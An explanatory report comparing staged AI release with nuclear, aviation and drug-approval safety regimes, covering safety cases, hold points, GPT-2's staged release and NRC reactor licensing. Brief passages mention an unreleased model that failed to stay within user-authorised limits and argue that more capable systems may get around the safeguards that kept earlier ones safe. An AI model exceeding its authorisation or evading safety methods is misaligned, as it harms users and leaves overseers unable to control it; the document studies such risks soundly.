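# Gradual release of AI systems compared with nuclear and high-reliability safety practice

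## What are iterative deployment and the prove-first norm?

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive AI systems in steps, learning from how people use each one, and adjusting the next system or step accordingly. OpenAI uses the term for its own policy. The prove-first norm requires an operator to show that a system is acceptably safe before it may operate. Nuclear power follows this norm, as do aviation and several other hazardous industries in their own forms. Both bear on whether people may start using a newly finished model before anyone knows everything it will do.

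### Iterative deployment and the stages of exposure

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states the principle that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company reasons that capability grows gradually, so experience with the current system helps make the next one safe. It describes a policy that still includes testing, with evaluations throughout training and deployment, and refers to release criteria in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks. For riskier models, it names narrower options, such as giving access only to trusted users or publishing a model's outputs instead of the model itself.

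So a release is rarely one event. A stage, in what follows, means one level of exposure, and the usual order runs from the fewest people to the most:

1. **Training.** The developer builds the model, and only its own staff and computers have contact with it.
2. **Internal use.** Employees put the model to work, for instance on writing code or on research for the next model.
3. **Limited outside access.** Chosen testers, customers or researchers can use it.
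4. **General access.** Anyone who signs up can use the model, which stays on computers under the developer's control. The developer can still carry out a rollback, meaning that it replaces the model with an earlier version or withdraws access.
5. **Published weights.** The developer posts the model's parameters for download. Anyone can then run or alter a copy of such an open-weights model.

Many models never reach the last stage, and some stop much earlier.

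AI models can pose risks well before their public release. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, use them internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model, which had advanced abilities relevant to attacking computer systems, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists three routes to harm at this stage: insiders misuse the model, outsiders steal it, or an autonomous system does something harmful. A thief can also copy a model's parameters during training, before internal use begins.

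The internal stage is also growing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes how developers rely more and more on their own models for engineering and AI research, with little visibility to outsiders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) infers that if companies test internal systems less systematically than public ones, they will tend to find faults only after something has failed. The paper acknowledges that part of its account is speculative because so little information is public. A rule that covers only public release would miss the first three of the five stages.

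### The prove-first norm and its tools

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that writes international nuclear safety standards, sets out the prove-first norm in its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006). An operator may build and commission a facility, or begin an activity, only after showing an independent regulator that the proposed safety measures are adequate. The amount of analysis required increases with the hazard, so a small radiation source needs less than a reactor.

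The duty to show safety continues after a plant opens. Operators must repeat the assessment as plants age and standards change, and study accidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The IAEA calls feedback from operation "a key means of enhancing safety". Nuclear operators therefore also learn from use, but the prove-first norm governs what they must show before that learning starts.

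The main tool for showing this is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. A safety case for one use therefore does not show that the system is safe for another. The British Ministry of Defence (MOD) likewise ties its definition to "a given application in a given environment", and the draft 2026 edition of the *glossary of terms* from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires a justification for each stage of an installation's life.

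Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their purely illustrative example for AI, the objective is a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope specifies who can access the model and which safeguards are running, and it allows a margin for the improvements that users and developers can be expected to make to the model after release. Once the model's abilities exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

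A hold point is a step that nobody may pass until a named body has accepted stated evidence. Under ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), the operator waits until ONR itself releases the hold. The IAEA's draft guide *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026) divides an installation's life into siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning, and allows one or more hold points within a stage. ONR may set hold points even during construction, when there may be no immediate radiological hazard, so that an early design choice does not rule out a safer one later. The nearest AI equivalent would be a hold point before a large training run. Buhl and colleagues mention the decision to start such a run as one that a safety case could inform.

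Existing AI law, at least as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* describes it, requires less than the prove-first norm. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. The paper describes no requirement that developers wait for anyone's acceptance.

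The last tool is defence in depth, which uses several independent protections so that no single failure leads to disaster. For nuclear plants, the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) sets out five levels, from preventing abnormal operation to limiting the harm from a radioactive release. OpenAI says it borrows the idea from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, and its layers include safety training, monitoring after release and information security. The IAEA also requires each level to work independently of the others. Engineers worry about common cause failure, where one event disables two protections at once. Two AI filters trained on the same examples could plausibly fail on the same input, so they would not count as two independent layers.

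### Who has to prove what

Both rules involve testing before release and monitoring afterwards, but they place the burden of proof differently when the evidence is incomplete. Iterative deployment, in its simplest form, lets a system go ahead unless someone shows it is dangerous, while the prove-first norm holds it back until someone shows it is safe. If the tests find nothing alarming but leave a good deal unexamined, only the first rule allows release. Buhl and colleagues make the prove-first presumption explicit by having a reviewer treat the system as unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise.

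Actual AI policies fall between these two poles. Several developers have adopted capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. Buhl and colleagues argue that test results showing a model is below every threshold could serve as the core of a safety case, but only if the developer also explains why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release in the chosen way. Following its own rules is evidence that a developer is disciplined, but the prove-first norm also requires it to show that the rules are good enough.

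The two approaches also differ in who judges whether a system is safe, which people often confuse with the burden of proof. OpenAI applies criteria that it wrote, while a nuclear operator has to satisfy an independent regulator. A company could accept the burden of proof without giving up the decision, by demanding a full safety case from its own staff, having outsiders review it, and letting its board decide. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulators require developers to give their reasons for going ahead. This goes part of the way toward the nuclear approach, but the developer still makes the decision.

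### Two ways to be wrong

Any rule for starting a hazardous system can fail by letting an unsafe system run or by keeping a safe one out of use.

Much of the harm from releasing an unsafe system falls on people who had no say in the release. Some falls on users, and some on people who never used the product, possibly in other countries. The developer bears a share through lawsuits and lost customers, but in a very large accident that share would be a small part of the total. Withholding a safe system harms the developer, which loses income and perhaps its lead over competitors, and everyone the system would have helped. A patient whose illness a model would have caught early is harmed by the delay, though neither the patient nor anyone else is likely to find out.

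This gives each possible judge a bias. A developer deciding alone bears all of its own losses from delay but only part of the damage from an accident. A regulator tends to get much of the blame for accidents but little for benefits that never arrived. These biases don't settle which rule is better, but they are reasons to examine closely who applies it.

Each side also acknowledges the error that the other wants to avoid. The IAEA wants protection "without unduly limiting the operation of facilities", and it requires that a facility's benefits outweigh its radiation risks. OpenAI accepts that a future model's risks may be unacceptable even given its benefits. They disagree about how likely each error is, how much harm it does, and whether that harm can be reversed. A developer can usually release a withheld system later but cannot undo a death, although delay can also lead to deaths.

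### An invented example

Suppose a developer finishes a model and expects the public to give it a million tasks a week. The model passes all the developer's tests, which cover half of the expected uses, such as drafting, translation and tutoring. The other half, which includes answering medical questions and running software unattended, has no tests. In those untested uses, the model has an undetected fault that causes a serious failure about once in every 100,000 tasks.

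Under iterative deployment, the developer takes the next step because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. It proceeds cautiously, opening the model to one per cent of the expected traffic for four weeks. Of the 40,000 tasks in that trial, 20,000 fall in the untested half. At one serious failure per 100,000 such tasks, the expected number of serious failures is 0.2, and the chance of seeing at least one is about 18 per cent. In roughly four such trials out of five, the developer sees no serious failure and opens the model to everyone. The untested half then brings 500,000 tasks and about five serious failures every week.

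The trial was still useful, because it would very probably have exposed a more common fault. One that occurred once in 1,000 tasks would have shown up about twenty times. But the small scale that limits harm in a trial also makes rare failures hard to find. General access reveals them quickly, including kinds that no tester had imagined. Whether it is acceptable to find failures this way depends on their consequences. Five wrong answers a week may be tolerable if somebody notices and corrects them, but general access is too late to discover a failure that could kill thousands the first time it happens.

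A prove-first reviewer would refuse general access because the evidence supports only half of the stated scope. The developer could write the missing tests or ask for permission to offer only the tested uses. Limiting the uses is hard because the developer would have to show that the model reliably blocks everything else. Buhl and colleagues expect that safety cases for frontier AI will often have to cover many people using a system in open-ended ways.

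What the developer learns then depends on its tests. Another 20,000 ordinary test tasks would be just as likely to miss the fault as the trial was. Testers who deliberately look for faults might do better, and the failures they trigger would hurt nobody if the test setting is properly sealed off. But they would still be guessing how the public will use the model. Meanwhile, people who wanted translation and tutoring would be waiting for a product that was fine for their purposes. If the model had contained no fault, the rule would have kept a safe system from the public until testing ended.

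### Learning or drift

Suppose the trial and the first months of general access go well, through luck or because the fault stays hidden. For its next model, the developer writes tests for 40 per cent of the expected uses, and again nothing bad happens. The developer may have learned which tests were a waste of effort, but it may also have grown used to a risk it has not measured.

Accident researchers use three terms that apply here. A high-reliability organisation runs a hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than its complexity would suggest. Resilience is the ability to notice, absorb and recover from trouble that nobody foresaw. Drift is a gradual move towards unsafe operation through small steps that each look reasonable. A developer that is building resilience and one that is drifting can both make a series of releases without a disaster, so they can look the same from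 outside, and perhaps from inside as well. Is staged release learning or drift, and how would we know?

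## Why do AI developers say gradual release is safer?

AI developers who favour gradual release give two main reasons. People use a model in ways that its makers would not have thought to test, and it is better to find a problem in a weak model than in a powerful one. OpenAI has argued along these lines in public since 2019, first to explain why it was withholding a model and later to explain why it was releasing them.

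### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write about a page of coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company declined to release the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It published a much smaller version for researchers and called the decision an experiment. OpenAI knew that other groups could reproduce the work, but it hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would have time to discuss what to do.

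By May OpenAI had turned the decision into a procedure, which it named staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions of the model and assess the effects after each one. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe four steps over nine months:

| 2019 | Version released | OpenAI's grounds at the time |
|---|---|---|
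| February | 124 million parameters | Much weaker than the full model |
| May | 355 million | Lower risk of misuse than the full model, and many other groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Little evidence of misuse, and more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse |

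OpenAI also gave four research groups private access to larger versions of GPT-2 before releasing them to the public. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's news stories. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that 72 per cent of one early group judged the stories credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, but a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples for that test. When the Cornell researchers repeated the work without this selection, readers scored the credibility of the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the small gap between the last two scores as a reason for publishing the full model.

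Other partners' results were less reassuring. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after fine-tuning, and the University of Oregon looked for bias. OpenAI's own detector identified text from the full model about 95 per cent of the time, but the company estimated that a usable system might need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. Even a low error rate matters when a detector checks many messages. If it wrongly flagged one human-written message in a hundred, it would flag 10,000 in every million.

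OpenAI also watched online forums for misuse. According to Solaiman and colleagues, its staff found people discussing misuse but no sign of anyone writing the code for it, and those people seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues add that skilled groups such as state agencies are much harder to observe, so the search could not rule out misuse by them.

OpenAI learned most of what it knew about GPT-2's dangers from partners working under private agreements. From public release, it also learned that unskilled people were not doing much with the model. In August the company had said that a partner's finding, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan for the last version, but it released that version as planned. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing the sequence partly to give others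 a full example of staged release. GPT-2 shows that a developer can carry out a staged release, but it is weak evidence that staged release catches dangers, because the model seems to have posed little danger.

### From a precaution to a principle

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, through an API, which lets outside developers send requests to a model running on the company's own computers. OpenAI could now see how people used the model and cut off their access, which it could not do with GPT-2's published parameters. In 2022 it published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, its most detailed account of what it had learned from deployment.

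OpenAI had mainly expected political disinformation, and had built its rules and detection tools around such threats. It did stop hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, but their purposes were far more varied, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The company had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists wrote long articles, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking. Academic benchmarks were also a poor guide to the problems that staff saw in practice.

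The following year, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* extended the argument from single products to the whole development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which OpenAI means AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one because people and institutions could adjust while the stakes were still fairly low. It hoped that deploying weaker versions first would avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published that April, added that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". But it also reported that OpenAI had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, so learning from use supplemented a long period of testing.

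The 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a theory of why gradual release works. OpenAI used to picture AGI as a single moment at which AI would jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were true, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and it bases its claim that deployment aids safety on this continuity. It cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the older approach and called it "outsized caution".

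### How other developers differ

Several groups took up staged release in 2019. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the largest versions of Grover, a model that wrote fake news, and studied how to detect its output. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds language models, also withheld some models. In 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs agreed on a short list of recommendations, *Best practices for deploying language models*, which included publishing what developers learned about safety and misuse.

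Anthropic accepts that safety research requires working with powerful models, but it has put more weight on a risk of releasing them. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, because it worried that showing off new abilities would speed up the race between developers. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A company can learn a lot from a release and still make the next few years more dangerous by speeding up that race.

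Google DeepMind also relies on continuity, though for a narrower purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) assumes that general capability does not make large jumps relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, so researchers can try out safety methods on weaker systems first. It also warns that AI could speed up AI research, in which case progress could be smooth relative to effort but still very fast in calendar time. This argument supports testing in steps, much of which a developer could do without releasing anything to the public.

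### The five premises

None of OpenAI's documents sets out the whole argument in one place. Taken together they rely on five premises:

1. Laboratory tests miss behaviour that appears in real use.
2. Each system is similar enough to the next for lessons to carry over.
3. Society needs time to adapt, and gradual release provides it.
4. Harm at each step is limited, and the developer can correct it.
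5. Developers use what they learn before they take the next step.

The argument that developers learn from gradual release holds only if four of these premises are true. The premise about society describes a separate benefit, which could exist even if developers learned nothing.

To support the claim about laboratory tests, a developer would have to point to problems that careful testing had missed and that surfaced only in use. OpenAI's 2022 post does this better than its other documents, citing unexpected kinds of misuse and length caps that turned out to be useless. But the post compares real use only with the testing that OpenAI happened to do at the time, and more varied testers might have found some of the same problems sooner. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long academic survey, proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early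 access. The board could pick a wider range of users than the developer would, and auditors would not have to fear losing access after an unflattering report. This might bring some of the benefit of real use before general access.

Evidence that successive systems resemble one another would be safeguards and predictions based on one model holding up on its successor before anyone adjusted them. GPT-2 ought to be the easiest case, since all four versions shared one design and one set of training data. Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors trained on text from the larger versions also worked well on the smaller ones, while detectors trained on the smaller versions did worse on the larger. Gradual release depends on lessons from smaller models applying to larger ones, and the detectors transferred less well in that direction. OpenAI is more cautious on this point than its slogan suggests.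 Its 2025 statement calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training methods. In *Our principles*, from April 2026, it expects the behaviour of advanced AI to become increasingly hard to predict.

The claim about harm requires an estimate of the worst that could plausibly happen at a given stage and a working way to stop it. OpenAI offers some evidence that it can stop harm, since it found and blocked people who abused GPT-3 (a later section discusses whether an AI release can be taken back). Its posts offer little about the worst plausible outcome beyond the remark that stakes are low for now. Its 2022 post ends by asking what kinds of incident the company "might still be failing to detect", and a developer that cannot answer that question does not know how much harm a stage has done.

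A convincing record that lessons reach the next system would list what the developer learned, what it changed in response, and which release the change preceded. The 2022 post provides part of this record. OpenAI had treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and did little to filter toxic text out of its training data. It filtered more for later models, using classifiers it had built after seeing real misuse. It also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some abuse because it had no clear policy. Later releases left less time for this kind of checking. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on OpenAI lists two launches in early 2025, the Deep Research tool and GPT-4.1, that came before their safety reports. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. A late report prevents outsiders from checking in time to object,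 though it doesn't prove that staff ignored earlier lessons.

### Time for society to adapt

The idea that a slow release gives people time to prepare goes back to GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the nine-month release would let researchers prepare defences and let the public learn to "mistrust everything they read a little more". In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues make the idea more exact. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given degree, whether by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it or remedying its effects. With AI-written election propaganda, for example, a law might deter people from producing it, a public warning might reduce its effect, and rerunning the vote might repair the damage. They argue for adaptation partly because controlling who has advanced systems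 gets harder as more developers become able to build them, and the controls also block good uses.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a leading developer first reaching a capability and that capability becoming widely available. During that period, governments and companies know what is coming and can prepare for it. For example, if a leading model learns to find flaws in common software and cheap copies can do the same eighteen months later, software makers have those eighteen months to find and repair the flaws.

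This defines the purpose of gradual release more precisely than OpenAI's posts do, and shows how it can fail. Release to a limited group can use the buffer well if that group includes the people who have to build the defences. General access uses up some of the buffer because attackers get the capability while defenders are still at work, and publishing the weights ends it. The buffer also has to be long enough for slow institutions to adapt. Nine months in 2019 was enough for researchers to build better detectors, but there was little sign that the public had adapted. This need for time is awkward for OpenAI, whose 2023 post recommending a gradual transition also forecast that the final stages would happen "pretty quickly" even if the start was slow.

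OpenAI has since come closer to treating the pace of development as part of the problem. Its *Built for broad benefit* favours an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, so that society's resilience can keep up. If the goal is to give society time to adapt, slowing development is a more direct way to do that than gradual release.

### Brundage's objection: who carries the burden?

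Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected to the 2025 statement within days of its publication. Nolan (2025) reported his objections in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage argued that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He wrote that none of the caution rested on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. He also argued that the statement's account of this history sets up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to get the company to stop shipping.

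The documents of 2019 mostly support him on the history. OpenAI's February announcement justified the decision by naming particular kinds of misuse and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. The best reply to him is that OpenAI had not yet promised any stages in February. MIT Technology Review noted at the time that the company switched from withholding the model to staged release only in May. So for the first three months OpenAI refused to publish the model and promised to discuss the decision again, and iterative deployment grew out of that. OpenAI now seems to accept something like this version. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, OpenAI's 2026 principles describe the worries about GPT-2 as overblown in hindsight but credit the episode with giving rise to iterative deployment.

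OpenAI can answer the concern about the burden of proof by pointing to the testing and release criteria in the same statement, and to its stated aim of acting before risks have fully appeared. Neither amounts to waiting for overwhelming evidence. But the statement doesn't settle what happens when the evidence is incomplete, which is when the burden of proof matters. If staff remember GPT-2 as the time the company looked foolish for being careful, they will probably lean towards release. Brundage's warning about that influence is plausible, but it is a prediction about the company's habits, which the text of the statement can't confirm.

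### Mowshowitz's objection: what if progress jumps?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that iterative deployment with proper precautions has been useful so far, but he disputes the premise that each system will resemble the next. He thinks AI has already changed abruptly several times, and he lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, as plausible examples. After such a change, a safeguard can stop working or guard against the wrong threat.

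Mowshowitz expects the most important jumps to come later, because a more capable system may be better at getting around the methods that kept its predecessors safe. Greater capability also makes any failure more harmful, so the safeguards would fail at about the time when failure does the most harm. Experience with earlier models would give little warning, since the methods worked on them. He also draws the opposite lesson from GPT-2. Nobody in 2019 knew what the full model would do in the wrong hands, and staged release let OpenAI test whether it was harmless while it could still stop. The test was not a mistake just because the model proved harmless. He concludes that iterative deployment is good only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

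Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that gradual release works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems were that similar.

A defender of OpenAI could reply that jumps are partly a result of how developers release models. If a company keeps three generations to itself and then publishes the fourth, users face a much bigger change than if they had met each one in turn. Continuity also allows for surprises, as long as trouble tends to show up first in a mild form. Both points have some force against the idea that developers should release nothing until they have built something very powerful. They are weaker against Mowshowitz's main worry, because a series of small releases doesn't help if a safeguard fails suddenly at some level of ability. One such failure would be enough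 to prove him right, since OpenAI's argument depends on resemblance holding at every dangerous step. Testing the new model itself in a sealed setting also avoids having to predict its behavior from the old one.

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI says that if a future model's risks outweigh its benefits, it expects to test the model in secure, controlled settings while it works on the risks. OpenAI would then have to learn from those tests what it once expected to learn from public use.

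In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems told CBS News "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before each next stage, and announced that the company had begun to write safety cases. OpenAI also trains its most advanced models without live internet access, because it cannot yet rely on them to behave well. Its own staff and board still run the reviews, and it still releases models in steps and learns from each one. But a model that fails a review now stays at its current stage until someone produces evidence that it can move on.

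## How do nuclear power and aviation prove safety before operation?

In the United States, a company that wants to run a nuclear power plant needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build it and again to operate it. The company then raises the reactor's power in steps and tests the plant at each one. Airlines and drug companies also have to satisfy an outside body before they expose the public to something new, and they too expand in steps. AI developers also learn in stages, but they differ from these industries mainly in who sets the conditions for the next step, and when.

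### One reactor, from application to full power

Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee went through the traditional two-step process, though very slowly. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), applied for a construction permit in 1971 and stopped building in 1985. TVA resumed construction in 2007, and the reactor entered commercial service in 2016.

The NRC decides whether to grant a construction permit mostly on the basis of the design. According to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the applicant submits a safety analysis report that describes the reactor, the site, a range of hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent or limit them. NRC staff check the design against the regulations, and an independent group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews the application separately. A three-member board must also hold a public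 hearing before the NRC grants the permit. For the operating licence, the applicant submits a final report covering the finished design and the operating and emergency procedures, and the staff and the committee each review the application again.

| Step at Watts Bar 2 | Date | Main evidence | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | January 1973 | Design, site data, accident analysis | The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor |
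| Operating licence | October 2015 | Final safety analysis, inspections of the built plant | The NRC |
| Fuel loading | December 2015 | Conditions of the licence | TVA, under NRC inspection |
| First chain reaction | May 2016 | Tests with fuel in place | TVA, under NRC inspection |
| 30, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent power | June to October 2016 | Tests at each level | TVA, under NRC inspection |

The permit date comes from the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to the Operation of Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2015), and the dates after licensing come from the Tennessee Valley Authority's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Unit 2 Initial Startup Report*. According to the NRC's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Reactivation*, the advisory committee endorsed the operating licence in February 2015 on condition that TVA finished the remaining inspections and open items. In May the commissioners authorised a senior official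 to issue the licence once the plant met the requirements. The NRC (2015) put its own effort at more than 200,000 hours over eight years, roughly the work of a dozen full-time staff.

Watts Bar Unit 2's licence allowed full power, but TVA took ten months to get there after loading the first fuel. POWER Magazine's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing* reports more than 40 required tests. In the last one, TVA suddenly halved the electrical load while the plant was running at full power, to check that the plant would settle safely. Earlier, a fire in a transformer outside the reactor had stopped testing for about a month.

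A newer licence shows the conditions between steps more clearly. Since 1989 the NRC has offered a combined licence, which covers construction and operation but still prevents the operator from loading fuel until the NRC has checked the finished plant. Under the NRC's *Combined License Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Unit 3*, a reactor in Georgia, the operator had to proceed in this order:

1. **Fuel loading.** The operator completes tests of the empty plant, and the NRC finds that the plant meets all the acceptance criteria in the licence.
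2. **Up to 5 per cent power.** The operator first completes tests with fuel in place but no chain reaction, and notifies the NRC.
3. **Up to 100 per cent, for testing only.** The operator first completes the low-power tests and notifies the NRC again.
4. **Normal operation.** The operator first completes the tests at rising power and sends a final notice.

Only fuel loading has to wait for the NRC's own finding. At the later steps, the operator compares its results with values predicted in the approved design documents, then tells the NRC that the tests have succeeded. It must report any violation of these conditions within 24 hours. Even the NRC's finding relies partly on the operator's work. The NRC (2022) based it on its own inspections and the operator's notices about 398 inspections, tests and analyses (World Nuclear News, *Vogtle 3 approved to load fuel*).

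S&P Global (2023) reports that testing before Vogtle 3's first chain reaction revealed vibrating pipes in the cooling system, which earlier checks had missed. While repairing those, workers found further problems with a valve, a flange and the flow through the coolant pumps. Tom Fanning, who ran the parent company, said they stopped to fix everything because "once you go nuclear and go critical, things become much tougher". One owner, with 45.7 per cent of the project, added $201 million to its cost forecast for the delay and the remaining work. Engineers also checked the twin reactor next door for the same faults, and it did better in its own tests.

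Some tests were required only on the first plant, or the first three plants, built to Vogtle's design. After operators in China ran several of these tests on reactors of the same design, the NRC removed three of them from the Vogtle licence. OpenAI similarly hopes to carry lessons from one model to the next, but successive AI models often don't share a design as the Chinese and American plants did.

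### The British safety-case regime

Britain relies more on the operator to make the safety argument. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a reactor without a licence from ONR, the nuclear regulator. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* says that a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case. While US applicants mainly show that their design meets detailed regulations, a British operator must also show that it has reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding protection until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add.

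ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors, does not prescribe the stages of a safety case. The operator usually proposes them and writes a new version of the case for each. There is typically one version for the early design, then one each before construction, testing without radioactive material, testing with it, and operation. The operator must then keep the case up to date and review it at least every ten years.

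The guide calls for an adequate case before the project moves to the next stage, but an adequate case can still have gaps. The operator may go ahead with an unresolved issue if it can justify doing so and has a plan to resolve the issue. It also has to list anything it cannot demonstrate until a later stage. This answers a common objection to the prove-first norm, that nobody can prove everything in advance. Nuclear regulators accept that some evidence will come only from running the plant, and they ask the operator to identify that evidence beforehand and show that getting it will be safe.

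### What the engineers have to show

A nuclear plant's safety analysis starts with design-basis accidents, a fixed list of accidents the plant must withstand without serious harm to the public. The best known is the sudden break of the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. US rules require calculations showing that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius) and meet several other limits. Applicants know these limits long before they submit their calculations.

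The applicant must also satisfy the single-failure criterion by showing that each safety system still works if any one of its components fails when the plant needs it. If one pump could cool the reactor, the plant needs at least two, with separate power supplies. Defence in depth adds protection against accidents that are not on the list. A pressurised-water reactor like Watts Bar 2 holds its radioactive material inside ceramic fuel pellets, the metal tubes around them, the steel vessel and pipes, and finally a containment building.

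Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely a serious accident is, which a list of accidents doesn't show. They first list the events that could start an accident, such as a leak or a power cut, and estimate how often each happens. For each event, they trace the sequences in which safety systems work or fail. To estimate the chance that each system fails, they use a fault tree, a diagram that breaks the failure down into combinations of smaller ones. Finally, they multiply the event's frequency by the probabilities along each sequence and add up the results for the sequences that end in damage to the reactor core.

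The NRC compares the results with two benchmarks: about one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of operation for each reactor, and about one large early release per 100,000 years. A large early release is one that lets out a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can get away. The NRC uses these benchmarks mainly to judge proposed changes to plants, and they are not legal limits. The United States had 100 licensed commercial reactors after it licensed Watts Bar 2. If all of them had been exactly at the first benchmark, the country could have expected about one core-damage accident per century. (A later section compares such estimates with the worldwide accident record.)

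### How a shared cause defeats redundancy

The weak point of this method is its assumption that protections fail independently. Suppose a plant has two identical emergency pumps, either of which can cool the reactor, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as the wrong oil or a mistake that one mechanic makes twice. The fault tree then has two branches, and the plant loses cooling if either one happens:

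- The pumps fail separately: 0.0095 × 0.0095 = 0.00009.
- The shared cause disables both: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

Together they come to about 0.0006, or 1 in 1,700, six times the first estimate. If the plant needs these pumps once every ten years and has no other way to cool the reactor, the frequency of core damage from this one sequence rises from one in 100,000 per year to about six in 100,000, more than half the NRC's benchmark for the entire plant.

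Adding another pump of the same kind does little good. The table compares this with adding a different type of pump that fails much more often, once in 20 attempts, but has nothing in common with the other two.

| Pumps installed | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Three identical | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
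| Two identical and one different | 1 in 200,000 | about 1 in 34,000 |

The 5 per cent figure is invented, but the result depends on it. Engineers estimate such figures from records of equipment failures at many plants over many years. The proof that a new reactor is safe therefore relies heavily on experience with older ones, and an industry without those records would have to guess at such figures.

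### Aviation and medicine also expand in steps

Aviation regulators have explicitly used service experience as evidence for extending operating limits. From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case one engine failed. As jet engines became more reliable, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 for aircraft and airlines that qualified. It looked for an engine shutdown rate of about 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours for 120 minutes, and about 0.02 for 180. It also expected an airline to fly under the 120-minute limit for about a year before applying for 180.

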